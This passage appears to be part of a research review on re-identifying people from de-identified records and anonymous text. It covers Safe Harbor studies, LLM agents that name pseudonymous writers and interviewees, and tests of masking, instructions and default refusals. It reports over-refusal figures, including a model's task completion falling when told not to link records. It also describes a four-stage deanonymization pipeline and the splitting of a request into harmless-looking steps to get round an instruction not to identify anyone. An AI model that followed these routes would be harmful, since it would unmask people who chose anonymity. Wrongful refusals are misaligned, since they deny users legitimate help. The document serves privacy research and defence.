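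Researchers' measurements of how often people can be found in Safe Harbor data range from almost never to one in four. Kathleen Benitez and Bradley Malin estimated in 2010 that between 0.01% and 0.25% of a state's population would be unique, depending on the state. In the study of about 15,000 health records in El Emam and colleagues' review, Peter Kwok and Deborah Lafky compared Safe Harbor records with a commercial marketing database. They found 216 patients with a unique combination of details and 28 possible matches, two of which were right.

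IntuitionLabs describes a field study in which Sweeney correctly named 25% of the participants in a Safe Harbor dataset. The data came from research that sampled air and dust in only 50 homes in two Californian communities, so there were few candidates.

In 2018, Ji Su Yoo, Sweeney and colleagues tested the same hospital records from Maine and Vermont with and without Safe Harbor. They took the names of people whose accidents or illnesses had been in the local news and looked for each person's hospital stay. Safe Harbor removed most of the matches to a single record, as its defenders would expect, but not all of them. In Maine, 28% of the names matched exactly one record in the data as the state released them, and 3% still did after the researchers applied Safe Harbor. In Vermont the figure fell from 34% to 11%.

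These percentages have different denominators. Kwok and Lafky counted every patient in the file, including many about whom a marketing database contains little information, while Yoo and colleagues counted only people a newspaper had already covered in some detail. The low figures therefore describe the average patient's risk from a searcher with a list of households, and the higher ones describe the risk to someone whose story is online. The higher figures are closer to the risk from a searcher who has a language model read local newspapers.

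Safe Harbor can also remove too much. *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (2018) points out that three-digit ZIP codes may be too coarse for accurate public health research. According to the same survey, the main reason to use Safe Harbor anyway is that the list is set by law, so a hospital that follows it runs less legal risk. Expert Determination can be fitted to the data and the recipient, but it depends on the expert's judgement.

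All these studies used tables. Doctors' notes are harder to de-identify, since any sentence can contain a clue. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Paradox of De-identification* that Safe Harbor suits an era of tables and ignores what quasi-identifiers in free text reveal about identity. Even the identifiers Safe Harbor lists are easy to miss. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test in which a model trained on one collection of notes found only 39% of the names in another hospital's nursing notes, while simple dictionary tools found 97%.

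Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, looked at what language models miss when their instructions list only the 18 types. Annotators had marked 5,322 identifying items in 100 notes from the cancer service of a Texas children's hospital, and the best model removed 96% of them. Of the 211 it missed, 61 were items that only local people would recognise as identifying, mostly abbreviations such as "TCH" for the hospital and the names of its buildings.

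Adding four local types to the instructions cut those 61 misses to 13. This is good evidence that a longer list can help a lot with few drawbacks, at least for a hospital that knows its own jargon. However, the share of the model's deletions that were correct fell from 88% to 81%, as it began to remove harmless clinical text. Some of those apparent mistakes were items the annotators had missed. The models had flagged 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and an expert who checked 49 of them found that all 49 should have been marked.

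Palacios and colleagues counted the items deleted but not the patients who could still be identified. They warn that in children's cancer care, a named specialist facility, a rare diagnosis and a date can together identify a patient even after every standard identifier has been removed. A model can delete the facility and the date, but deleting the diagnosis too would leave the note of little use to researchers.

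## What language models can infer and link

The GDPR's identifiability test and the statisticians' objection about unique records both depend on how much effort a search takes. Premise 3 of the argument against category rules is that AI models have greatly reduced that effort. Researchers began to measure the change in 2023 by testing whether models could guess strangers' ages and incomes, and since early 2026 they have tested whether models can find strangers' names.

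### Guessing facts about a writer

In *Beyond Memorization*, Robin Staab and colleagues tested how well nine language models could infer personal details from 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles. The researchers first read the comments themselves and labeled what they could infer about each writer's age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth, which took about 112 hours. The best model's first guess matched their labels about 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched about 95% of the time. The models cost a hundredth as much as human readers and took 1/240 of the time.

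In one example, a writer complains about always getting stuck at a junction on the way to work, "waiting for a hook turn". A list of sensitive data types would not include road junctions, but GPT-4 used the comment to place the writer in Melbourne, where drivers often have to make this unusual turn.

The labels came from the researchers and not from the Reddit users, so the 85% measures how often a model's answer matched a careful human reader's. It doesn't cover anything such a reader would have missed. Most of the test was also fairly easy. The researchers graded each of their 1,184 labels for difficulty from 1 to 5, and almost three quarters were in the two lowest grades. Only 89 were in the two highest, for which the readers could use a search engine. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models make inferences quickly and cheaply than that they make inferences people can't.

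Guesses like these don't identify anyone by themselves. Suppose a model correctly infers that a writer is a 47-year-old woman in Melbourne. The city has about five million residents, and perhaps 30,000 of them fit that description. Singling her out would take another 15 bits of information, roughly what the veterinary nurse revealed by mentioning a job and twins.

Phones hold richer material than forum posts. For *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), Radway, Robert and colleagues built an app, Priva-See, to simulate what an advertising company could learn from the permissions people grant. In the United States, 465 people installed it on their own phones. The app sent calendar entries, contacts, the phone's current location and up to ten photos to two models that Meta had released in 2024. Each person then rated the five inferences the models made about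 them.

Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate and 17.8% extremely inaccurate. Some of the correct ones were intimate, such as a diagnosis of ADHD and the name of the medication. The mistakes often came from sensible assumptions that were false. A third of the inaccuracies concerned income, such as when a model inferred that someone in a rich neighbourhood was rich. In another case, the model inferred from a photo that the phone's owner rode horses, but the rider was the owner's daughter.

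The accuracy figures are probably a little too high, because about a quarter of the inferences were about "you or someone close to you", and most people know somebody who has had a stressful year or a medical appointment. A company could get more accurate results, though, because Radway and colleagues limited the computation to about three minutes per person and used models that were already old.

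Few of the inferences would have identified anybody. About 2% contained an exact address, and about 2% named the user, a friend or a relative. But the researchers had asked for sensitive facts, not names, and an app on someone's phone has little need to infer who the user is. Priva-See shows that models can infer medical history from a calendar, but it doesn't test whether they can identify who wrote an anonymous text.

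### Matching accounts to people

Simon Lermen and colleagues did this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, published in February 2026. They began with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had all linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model removed the users' direct identifiers, and then an agent with web search received a summary of each user's posts and tried to name the person.

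The agent proposed 251 names, of which 226 were right, so its *precision*, the share of its identifications that were correct, was 90%. Its *recall*, the share of all targets that it correctly identified, was 67%. It declined to guess in nearly all the remaining cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. On two smaller groups of Reddit users, recall was between 25% and 52%, and precision between 72% and 90%.

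An agent that searches the open web is hard to study, because nobody outside the search company can tell how much of its success is due to the search engine. For their larger experiments, Lermen and colleagues therefore used fixed collections of profiles and divided the work into four stages.

1. *Extract.* A model reads someone's posts and condenses them into a profile of jobs, places, interests and other revealing details.
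2. *Search.* Software turns each profile into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. It then finds the candidates closest to the target.
3. *Reason.* A model compares the details of the closest candidates and picks the likeliest, or none.
4. *Calibrate.* The system estimates how confident it should be in each match and discards those below a chosen threshold.

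The last stage does the same job as the final step of Narayanan and Shmatikov's method for re-identifying people from their film ratings. With a higher threshold, it names fewer people and makes fewer mistakes.

In the main test, the system searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles, as someone might who knows a person's name and wants to find what they write under a pseudonym. At 99% precision, it found 45.1% of the matching accounts. The older film-rating method, adapted to attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages, found 0.1%. Embeddings without the reasoning stage found 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from having a model compare the candidates in detail.

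The gap between 45.1% and 0.1% is due more to the material than to the two methods. The older method needs every detail to be in a column, as film ratings are, so it is poorly suited to ordinary writing. A human investigator can read ordinary writing and is therefore a fairer comparison. Lermen and colleagues think a skilled investigator would notice the same clues as their system but would need hours to follow them up.

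Further experiments tested how much people have to reveal to be matched. The researchers took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films in both the site's main film forum and more specialised ones, and treated each person's posts in the two places as separate accounts. Using only the films and what people wrote about them, the system matched 8.5% of the accounts at 90% precision. The figure was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. In another test, the researchers split Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later account, one year apart. The system matched about a third of these at 99% precision from a pool of 10,000 candidates.

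Rocher and colleagues' scaling law raises the question of how well such results hold up in a large population. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. If recall keeps falling linearly with the logarithm of the number of candidates, it would be about 45% with a million. That decline is gradual, but nobody has tested the system in that range.

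### Interviews with scientists

The people in the Anthropic Interviewer dataset had more reason to expect anonymity than the Hacker News users, who had never tried to hide. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its AI had conducted with professionals about how they use AI at work. Certain details, such as names and publication titles, had been removed from the 125 interviews with scientists. The interviewer had asked each scientist to describe a recent project from first idea to final result.

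Li found 24 interviews that seemed to discuss published work and had an AI model with web search look for the publications. The model found a convincing match for six of the interviews. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. The models' safeguards did not prevent these matches.

Matching an interview to a publication doesn't always identify the person, because most scientific papers have several authors. Some of the six were theses, which have only one. In a seventh case the model was just as confident, but Li rejected the match because the scientist's paper was apparently still under review. The model had found earlier papers by much the same group, and Li expects the interview to become easier to trace once the new paper is out.

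Two other teams tried the same interviews. Lermen and colleagues' agent named 11 of 33 scientists, and the researchers judged nine of those names correct. Ko and colleagues confirmed six, but could not tell whether these were the same people as Li's six, since neither team has published the names. In one case the agent matched a scientist's description of their research philosophy to nearly the same words on a public profile.

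The teams first set aside interviews that offered little to search for. They then reported matches for six of 24 and nine of 33 scientists, or about a quarter of those remaining. These matches amount to 5% and 7% of all 125 scientists. None of the scientists has publicly confirmed a match, so the figures depend on the researchers' judgement of how well an interview fits a paper.

A list of sensitive data would cover little in the interviews, even though they include participants' doubts about their own technical skills, criticism of colleagues, and uses of AI that an employer or a journal might not allow. When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their transcripts published, and called the removal of details "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

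Wen and Li note that these experiments go further than the earlier work on attributes because the model also identifies people by name. Ko and colleagues tried two more kinds of text. The first was search histories that the internet company AOL published in 2006, with numbers in place of users' names. From well over a million long histories, the researchers selected 40 that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. For ten of these, the agent proposed names that the researchers could corroborate. The second was a set of 30 ChatGPT conversations, from which the agent found only one name. They could confirm that it was correct because the conversations came from a group of at most 12 people that included the researchers. Most of the conversations only narrowed the search to a broad group.

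### Names that nobody asked for

In all these cases, somebody wanted a name. Ko and colleagues also tested whether models link anonymous records to a person when the user only wants an ordinary analysis. They created pairs of ten-row tables, one anonymous and one with customer numbers or similar labels. Exactly one person appeared in both. In one example, the user asks whether customers who write many product reviews also spend more. Answering requires both tables, but it doesn't require saying which reviewer is which customer.

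The researchers gave three models 60 pairs of tables and varied only the request. The results table shows how often each model identified the person who appeared in both tables of a pair.

| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone who is in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a particular customer | 72% | 85% | 98% |

Naming the person was mostly unnecessary for the ordinary tasks, since GPT-5 completed 87% of them while identifying someone in only 13%. One could still object that the first row is unfair to the models. Ko and colleagues discarded any task that a model could complete with only one of the tables, so the user had in effect asked for a comparison, and a diligent analyst would notice the overlap. Claude 4.5 completed 97% of the tasks, and the experiment doesn't rule out that some of its extra success over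 GPT-5 came from making the connection.

The data was all invented and had only ten rows and one guaranteed match, so the percentages can't predict what happens in a company's real files. But they confirm that a purpose rule can miss re-identification, since an employee who asks about reviews and spending may get the name of an anonymous critic.

The film ratings were a more demanding test. Given only two ratings, each up to a star off and up to three weeks out in date, GPT-5 found the right person among 1,000 in 79% of cases. The older algorithm, designed by specialists, managed between 56% and 60%, and Claude 4.5 only 53%. With eight ratings, all of them were right at least 97% of the time, so the models hardly improved on the algorithm. With only general instructions in ordinary language, though, the models could do the task without a specialist.

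### Starting from a name

A searcher can also start with a known person and use a model to collect everything they can find about that person. This shows how easily a model can do the collecting that re-identification needs, although it isn't re-identification itself.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an agent that collects facts about a person, starting from their name and employer or university, and tested it on 30 consenting computer scientists. The most accurate version produced about 96 statements per person, 93% of them correct, for less than $3. Human experts spent 18 minutes on each person and found about 15 facts, all correct, though they might have found more with more time. About seven of the agent's statements per person were false, and a reader would have to work out which ones.

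Thirty volunteers from a wider range of occupations then checked the agent's findings about themselves and confirmed 92% of the facts. One volunteer kept a public account about restaurants and hobbies. The agent used the times and places of the posts to work out a weekly journey between two cities, the location of the family home and a rough estimate of the volunteer's wealth. The volunteer confirmed all of it and was shocked, because no single post had contained any of these facts.

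*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), published on December 1, 2026, is the largest comparison with professionals. An agent answered intrusive questions about consenting volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts, and matched professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost. According to a Chinese news report, ifeng's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026; roughly, "AI can now unmask everyone"), three experienced private investigators and the agent each tried to answer 88 questions about seven volunteers. The investigators scored 55% on average after about four hours, at a cost of $284. The agent reached that score for $16, and 78% for $70.

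The investigators could use their usual software, including AI. They could not knock on doors or phone anyone, which is a large part of the job, so the result covers only what someone can learn through desk research. The sample was also small, with seven volunteers.

The team also had the agent write full dossiers on about 140 people, at roughly $100 each. The 89 volunteers who rated theirs gave an average of 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy. Their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce such a dossier, which would cost about $2,200 at the investigators' rates. Four fifths of the volunteers found something in their dossier that shocked them.

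Several volunteers had believed that the information the agent found was hidden. The dates it listed for one volunteer's relationships overlapped, which exposed an affair. It also gave the home address of another volunteer, who was certain that the address had never been online and that the agent must have deduced it. One dossier mentioned that a volunteer's father had disappeared years before, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know.

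The agent also found an anonymous social media account that one volunteer had used for a long time, so a search for facts about a named person ended in re-identification. Similarly, a colleague at the hospital could ask for a general profile of the nurse, without mentioning a blog, and get an answer that lists the details about the ferry, viola and pastry under the nurse's name.

### The price of a search

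Lawyers use the term *practical obscurity* for the protection information has when it is hard to collect. The US Supreme Court used the phrase in 1989, when it let the FBI withhold a man's compiled criminal record even though the separate entries were public in courthouses and police stations around the country. Collecting the entries took so much work that the Court treated the compilation as different from its parts. Paleka and colleagues apply the idea to everyone with personal information online, writing that "the average person was never worth the effort of an investigation".

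The fall in price matters little to someone with many rich or determined enemies. A hospital that badly wanted to know who wrote the nurse's blog could always have paid an investigator a few hundred dollars. The lower price matters more to people whose secrets are worth $10 to somebody, and to anyone caught in a search of a whole forum. If a government wanted the names behind 10,000 anonymous accounts, investigators spending an hour on each would cost about $710,000 at the rates in Paleka and colleagues' study, while an agent would cost between $10,000 and $40,000 at Lermen and colleagues' prices.

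These prices exclude the work of building the systems, which the researchers have deliberately not published. But Li also gave the task to ordinary chat services with web search and had similar success without any programming. Searching a fixed pool also requires someone to collect tens of thousands of profiles first, and websites can slow this down. An agent that searches the web for one person at a time doesn't need such a collection.

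### Who can be found

Nearly all the people researchers have identified had a lot of public information about them. Scientists publish papers, programmers have professional profiles, and the first 30 people in Chen and colleagues' study were authors at a computer science conference. Chen and colleagues describe their results as a possible upper bound for this reason. The nurse's orchestra put its programmes online, and the local paper wrote about the pastry cook. A nurse who had never performed in public or appeared in the paper would be much harder to identify, no matter how much the blog revealed.

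Most of the pseudonyms in these experiments were also artificial. Lermen and colleagues hid the names of people who had been open about them, because unmasking anyone on Hacker News or Reddit who was really anonymous could have harmed that person. Someone who writes under their own name has no reason to be vague about an employer or a city, and those details remain after the name is removed. The researchers accept that this probably makes their targets easier to identify than average. Splitting one person's Reddit comments into two accounts has a different flaw, because the two halves are more alike than the public and secret accounts of someone who is trying to keep them separate.

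The results were lower for the interviews and the ChatGPT conversations, which are closer to the task of naming any given anonymous writer. The 67% for Hacker News should therefore not be read as the chance that an agent can do this. Researchers can't easily get a better estimate, because nobody can check the identities of the people who hide most carefully.

People don't fully control how much information about them is public. Three quarters of Chen and colleagues' volunteers found that others had published information about them without their consent. Universities announce prizes, clubs post results and relatives share photographs. Paleka and colleagues also tested active concealment with one volunteer, who planted false clues online. One clue was a note thanking an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements. According to ifeng, the agent used 5% more of its budget to check the girlfriend.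 It then wrote in its dossier that the subject seemed to be practising mild, deliberate obfuscation. One case proves little, but it suggests that a few lies won't mislead an agent that compares sources.

### Wrong names

If the government in the example above got the same results as Lermen and colleagues did on Hacker News, it would correctly identify about 6,700 of the 10,000 account holders. It would also attach the wrong names to about 740 accounts, and the people named might never have posted on the forum.

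In practice the share of wrong names would probably be higher, because many anonymous writers can't be found at all. Let π be the share of targets who have a true match among the candidates. Of these, the system names a share t correctly and gives a share w the wrong name. Of the targets with no match, it names a share f anyway, always wrongly. In slightly changed notation, Lermen and colleagues give the precision as

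πt / (πt + πw + (1 − π)f)

As an invented example, suppose t is 50% and w and f are both 2%. If every target has a match, precision is 96%. If only one target in 100 has a match, precision falls to 20%, so four out of five names are wrong, even though t, w and f are unchanged.

Lermen and colleagues expect a careful system to make wrong guesses at about the same low rate on ordinary profiles as on the ones they tested. Even if they are right, the calculation shows that the names could be much less reliable. A searcher can compensate by setting a stricter threshold. In their experiments, a simpler version of the system, held to 90% precision, could still find about 9% of the people who had a match, even if only one target in 10,000 had one. But to set the threshold correctly, a searcher needs some idea of how rare matches are, and usually won't have one.

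A wrong answer from a model can also look well researched. The dossiers in Paleka and colleagues' study averaged 12,800 words, and 97% of the people who read their own found at least one mistake. One dossier listed a volunteer's family cat, which had a Facebook account, as the volunteer's sister. Another contained a false claim that a volunteer had exaggerated their achievements, which the volunteer thought could end a career. The readers judged that 13% of the false statements they rated could do serious harm.

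The volunteers recognised these mistakes because they were reading about themselves. A stranger would have to check each claim against its sources, which still takes a lot of work. Li read seven interviews and the matching publications in full before accepting six of the matches. Someone who has paid $4 for the name of an anonymous blogger may not check it, and the viola player whom the model wrongly picked would then have to prove that they don't write the blog.

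## How masking and refusals perform against re-identification

Researchers need to know who the targets are to measure how well a defence prevents re-identification. Anthropic's published interviews with scientists and other professionals don't include that information. When Wen and Li ran an agent on all 1,250 interviews, it reported a confident match for 124, but in 60 of those cases it had only found Anthropic's dataset. After repeated runs, 43 interviews (3.4%) consistently led to the same person, but nobody has confirmed those names.

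Wen and Li therefore invented 822 interviews with real people whose names they knew, which make up their AgentDoxx benchmark. The people had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where users answer questions about their lives and work, and had linked to web pages about themselves. A language model used facts from those pages to write each interview, in which the person discusses using AI at work. The interviews describe employers and publications without naming them, and the researchers removed all personal names. Thirty people who judged a mix of real and invented interviews correctly identified which were which 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

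The researchers tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings. They told the models to identify the interviewee and allowed most of them up to ten web searches, with results from r/IAmA removed. The five best configurations each identified 47–48% of the interviewees. The models often suggested several names and rated their confidence. For the six strongest configurations, 89–97% of the names marked high-confidence were right.

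Professors were the easiest to identify. The average configuration confidently and correctly named 51% of them, compared with 6% of actors. Wen and Li say this is because a professor's field, employer and publications are all publicly indexed and together fit one person, while an actor shares each credit with a large cast. Journalists, filmmakers and company heads or founders make up over two fifths of the sample, so most people in it have far more public careers than a nurse who plays the viola.

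### Six defences on the same interviews

Wen and Li tested the defences on 143 interviews with 12 configurations. They chose only interviews from which at least one configuration had already identified the person, so the results don't estimate the risk to people in general, and the differences between defences are more informative than the rates. The five configurations that identified about 48% of all 822 people identified 95–97% of the people in this subset.

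One defence used Presidio for *entity masking*, a category rule that hides names, places and other listed types. In a second version, a model also paraphrased the masked text.

For another defence, the researchers used a model to analyse the agents' searches and results and mark the passages that had revealed people's identities. They then trained a small model to find similar passages in new interviews, which they either redacted or paraphrased. They also tried replacing true facts about each person with plausible false ones. Finally, they tested a purpose rule by leaving the text unchanged and instructing the models not to identify anyone.

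| Defence | Characters changed | People identified, average of 12 configurations | People identified by the most successful configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Entity masking | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Paraphrase of learned passages | 0.91% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Entity masking and paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Redaction of learned passages | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
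| False details | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| Instruction not to identify | None | 21.6% | 58.0% |

Entity masking with Presidio helped the least. After masking, 85.3% of the people were still identified by at least one configuration, and the model Kimi K3 identified that share by itself. Wen and Li explain that the identifying information is mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and the years it lasted. Presidio has little to mask in such phrases.

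Redacting the learned passages worked much better, but it also removed six times as much text, which may explain some of the improvement. It can't explain all of it, because false details changed only 0.85% of the characters and protected people about equally well.

False details have other drawbacks. Several models flagged the altered facts as inconsistent with the rest of the interview, attributed them to transcription errors, and still named the right person. An interview with invented facts may also be of little use to researchers. False details may also lead an agent to name the wrong person. In the main experiment, when agents had the right name in their search results but settled on a different answer, that answer was another specific person 82% of the time.

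All the reductions may be slightly overstated because agents' results vary between runs. An agent that identified someone once might fail on a second attempt even with no defence.

On average across the 12 configurations, the instruction protected people best. But a searcher can pick whichever configuration works. With the most successful configuration against each defence, the instruction let through 58% of identifications, about the same as false details or redaction.

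### How much a better list helps

Entity masking might have done better with a longer list. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented medical appointments, meetings and chatbot conversations. Each text contained one direct identifier and five other details, such as an occupation or a date of birth, based on US census records. After a tool masked the text, a language model tried to recover the details. The researchers counted a person as re-identified if the model recovered the direct identifier, or if its correct guesses gave a better than one-in-five chance of picking the right person from the US population.

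Masking with Presidio cut the share of people re-identified from 100% to 41% when the texts stated details in a standard form. When the texts used slang or odd formatting, the share fell only from 98% to 77%. When they only implied the details, the attacking model did worse even without masking, and the share barely changed, from 32% to 30%. Presidio also did much worse in Spanish and Chinese. In a smaller test with standard wording, 48% of people were still re-identifiable after masking in English, compared with 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese.

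Krčo and colleagues then varied the list itself. They used a more thorough method, in which one model repeatedly rewrites a text while another tries to guess the listed attributes from it. These are the results for details in standard form:

| List given to the rewriting model | People re-identified |
|---|---|
| The 15 types of detail that the test used | 2% |
| The same 15 types and 10 others | 8% |
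| Five of the 15 types, chosen at random | 44% |
| Presidio's standard list | 56% |

With the right types listed, the method removed nearly all the risk, and adding ten unnecessary types did little damage. But the researchers knew the right types because they had written the test. Anyone who masks a real interview has to guess which details matter, and Presidio's default list left more than half of the people exposed. Even with the ideal list, 18% were re-identifiable when the text only implied the details.

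Removing every statement of a listed fact also leaves much of the evidence for it. The model that Zaman and Garimella used to guess Indian users' religion from scrubbed ChatGPT histories also guessed the country, gender and age group of 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. It had first filtered out the users' open statements about themselves. On the 0-to-1 scale used for religion, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always guessing the most common answer. For country and gender, the first 5% of a user's history was typically enough.

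Language partly explains the high score for country, since Brazilians mostly write in Portuguese. These guesses are also far from identifying anyone. Knowing that a user is male and lives in India, for example, leaves about 700 million candidates. The model also made systematic mistakes. It classified half of the women as men, often because they asked about technical subjects, and placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age group. Scrubbing therefore protected some people only because the model fell back on stereotypes and guessed wrong about them.

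Filters that check a model's answers may have even more trouble with implied information. *Beyond Refusal* (Suleymanov, Rajabov and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two safety classifiers detected sensitive content that an answer conveyed through its meaning rather than through a recognisable item such as a phone number. They scored 0.01 and 0.17 on the same kind of scale. This is only loose evidence about re-identification, because the sensitive content included defamation and dangerous misinformation as well as personal traits. Still, the result suggests that developers can't rely on an existing safety filter to detect implied information in a model's answers.

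### Telling a model not to identify anyone

AgentDoxx gave models a broad instruction not to try to work out the real identity of anyone described in a text, and to avoid anything that could help with re-identification. The models received this instruction together with a request to identify the interviewee, and which of the two they followed depended heavily on the model.

| Configuration | People identified without the instruction | People identified with it | Interviews where the person's name still appeared in search results |
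|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest reasoning effort | 95.1% | 0% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 0% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.2% | 50.3% | 67% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning effort | 61.5% | 58.0% | 62% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.7% | 47.6% | 57% |

Llama 4 Maverick identified slightly more people after it was told not to, presumably by chance. Models that reasoned for longer tended to comply more. The instruction reduced GPT-5 Mini's identification rate from 84.6% to 11.2% at high reasoning effort but hardly changed it at minimal effort.

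Some of the compliance was superficial. Models withheld a name 989 times across all 12 configurations and 143 interviews, but in 58% of these answers they still described what made the person distinctive. In one answer, the model declined to give a name but mentioned a research fellow in biochemical engineering, two named institutions and an unusual type of lectureship, which anyone could put into a search engine to get the name.

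In 37% of the 989 cases, the name had already appeared in the model's search results. This is harmful only if someone sees the results, but many products let users open the pages an agent has visited, and companies may keep logs. In one case, the agent used the person's real name in two of its eight searches, received eight pages about that person, and then returned an empty answer. A test that checked only final answers would have counted this as a success.

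The instruction might also miss requests that don't mention identity. In their study of the real Anthropic interviews, Wen and Li split the task into steps that looked harmless. Models first worked out what kind of public work someone in the interviewee's occupation would have, such as papers or films. They then extracted descriptions of that work from the interview and searched for matches. These steps produced 27 of the 43 consistent matches, while direct requests produced 42. Wen and Li did not try the steps with the instruction in place, so it is unknown how many of the 27 it would have prevented.

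Ko and colleagues had more success with a similar instruction. In their experiment with pairs of tables, it cut the share of ordinary analyses in which Claude 4.5 linked an anonymous record to a customer from 77% to 7%. The share fell from 40% to 5% for o4-mini and from 13% to zero for GPT-5. At least in tables of ten rows, an instruction about what the model itself may do can evidently prevent most of these accidental links, which a rule about the user's aim would miss.

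In both experiments, the researchers wrote the instruction. A hospital that gives its staff an AI model can add one too. But someone who pays for direct access to a model to unmask a blogger usually writes the model's instructions and will leave this one out. Only the model's default refusals then protect the blogger.

### What models refuse by default

In AgentDoxx, the models rarely refused. With no special instruction, the five best configurations identified at least 95% of the 143 people, so their built-in refusals could have protected at most 5%.

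Requests for help with surveillance also often succeed. For *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026), researchers made 55 plain requests on ChatGPT's public website without logging in or trying to trick the model. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of them (60%). The topics ranged from planning camera networks to profiling individuals and unmasking anonymous accounts. The 60% figure is not a general rate of compliance, because the researchers picked the requests to show the range of possible answers, and some have legitimate uses. The researchers judged the content of the answers but did not test whether the advice worked.

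If developers train models mainly on lists of sensitive types, the models should refuse requests for some types more often than others. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) found this pattern when they tested the memory of five commercial AI products, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They created accounts for invented people, mentioned 83 personal facts in conversation, and later tried to get the facts back with urgent or misleading requests. The products refused 31.3% of requests for identifiers such as passport numbers, the highest rate for any type, and 4.8% of requests for preferences.

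The requests came from the account that had supplied the facts, so a refusal would protect the account's owner only from someone else who had got into it. Jarin and colleagues' second experiment is closer to a real disclosure. They had Gemini write and send emails to another person, and checked whether the emails contained remembered facts that had not come up in the current conversation. Gemini disclosed 71% of the facts at least once. It disclosed only 10% of identifiers, but its emails revealed a miscarriage and a family's rejection of someone who had come out as gay. Most of the facts that could help single out the nurse, such as a hobby or a change of career, are more like these personal details than like identifiers.

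Models that read images show a different pattern. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 50 of them on pictures and documents about 40 invented people. On average, the models refused about 3–4% of requests to recognise or read out personal information in an image, 8% of requests to match information to the right person across several images, and 4% of requests to connect a picture with a text. They were somewhat more cautious about linking information than reading it, but still allowed most linking. They also protected physical and social traits more than identity details, roughly the reverse of what Jarin and colleagues found. Developers' lists evidently don't produce the same refusals in every setting.

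Results varied widely around the averages. GPT-5, a 2025 model, could often link the material but refused about 45% of the tasks that required reasoning about a person. When it did answer, it was right 91% of the time. As in AgentDoxx, it refused more often with more reasoning, from 30% of the tasks at low effort to 68% at high effort. At medium effort, it refused 43% of requests in English and 56% in Chinese.

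### Refusing too much

A model that refused every question about a person would protect the nurse completely, so the rate of wrongful refusals matters as much as the rate of identifications prevented. For example, withholding the email address on a researcher's university page would clearly be a wrongful refusal. The researcher put it there so that strangers could write, but a model may refuse to repeat it because it has the same form as a private address. None of these experiments measures how often such refusals happen. They use requests that models arguably should refuse, or tasks that contain little information people want strangers to have.

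The closest measurement comes from Ko and colleagues, who recorded how many tasks the models still completed after being told not to link records. For ordinary analyses, completion fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model. When users asked for a particular customer's anonymous record, Claude 4.5 linked the customer to the record in 3% of cases, down from 98%, but its task completion fell from 99% to 45%. GPT-5 reduced linkage almost as much, and its task completion fell by only 5 percentage points.

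Ko and colleagues call Claude's result "substantial over-refusal". This is only partly fair, because the users in those tasks had asked for re-identification, and a model that refuses to identify a customer can't be expected to complete the task. But GPT-5's result shows that much of the work could be done without naming anyone. The loss of 5 to 10 points on ordinary analyses is more worrying, because those users hadn't asked for re-identification.

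When few requests are harmful, most refusals can be mistakes even if a model rarely refuses a harmless request. Suppose one in 1,000 questions about people is an attempt to identify someone who wants to stay anonymous, and a model refuses 90% of these attempts and 2% of the other questions. Out of 100,000 questions, it correctly refuses 90 and wrongly refuses 1,998, so about 96% of its refusals go to people with ordinary reasons for asking.

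Some of those people would be doing something very similar to re-identification. A student who half remembers a paper may describe its method and ask who wrote it. An agent that traces an interview to a scientist performs the same search. A historian may ask who wrote an anonymous pamphlet from 1776. A purpose rule has to separate these requests from an attempt to unmask the nurse, and the text of the question may not be enough to tell them apart.

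Masking software makes the same kind of mistake when it removes harmless words. In Krčo and colleagues' main test of standard wording, Microsoft's Azure service often did this, although it left 22% of people re-identifiable, the lowest share for any one-pass masking tool. A prompt from Anthropic, used with GPT-4.1, left 26% re-identifiable and kept the text much closer to the original. The second result may well be preferable for a hospital that wants to study its notes.

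### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run it on their own or rented computers. Its developer can train it to refuse certain requests, but the person who runs it can choose the instructions and train the refusals away. In AgentDoxx, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, both open-weight, were among the five best configurations. Kimi K3 largely obeyed the instruction not to identify people, but it had that instruction only because Wen and Li included it.

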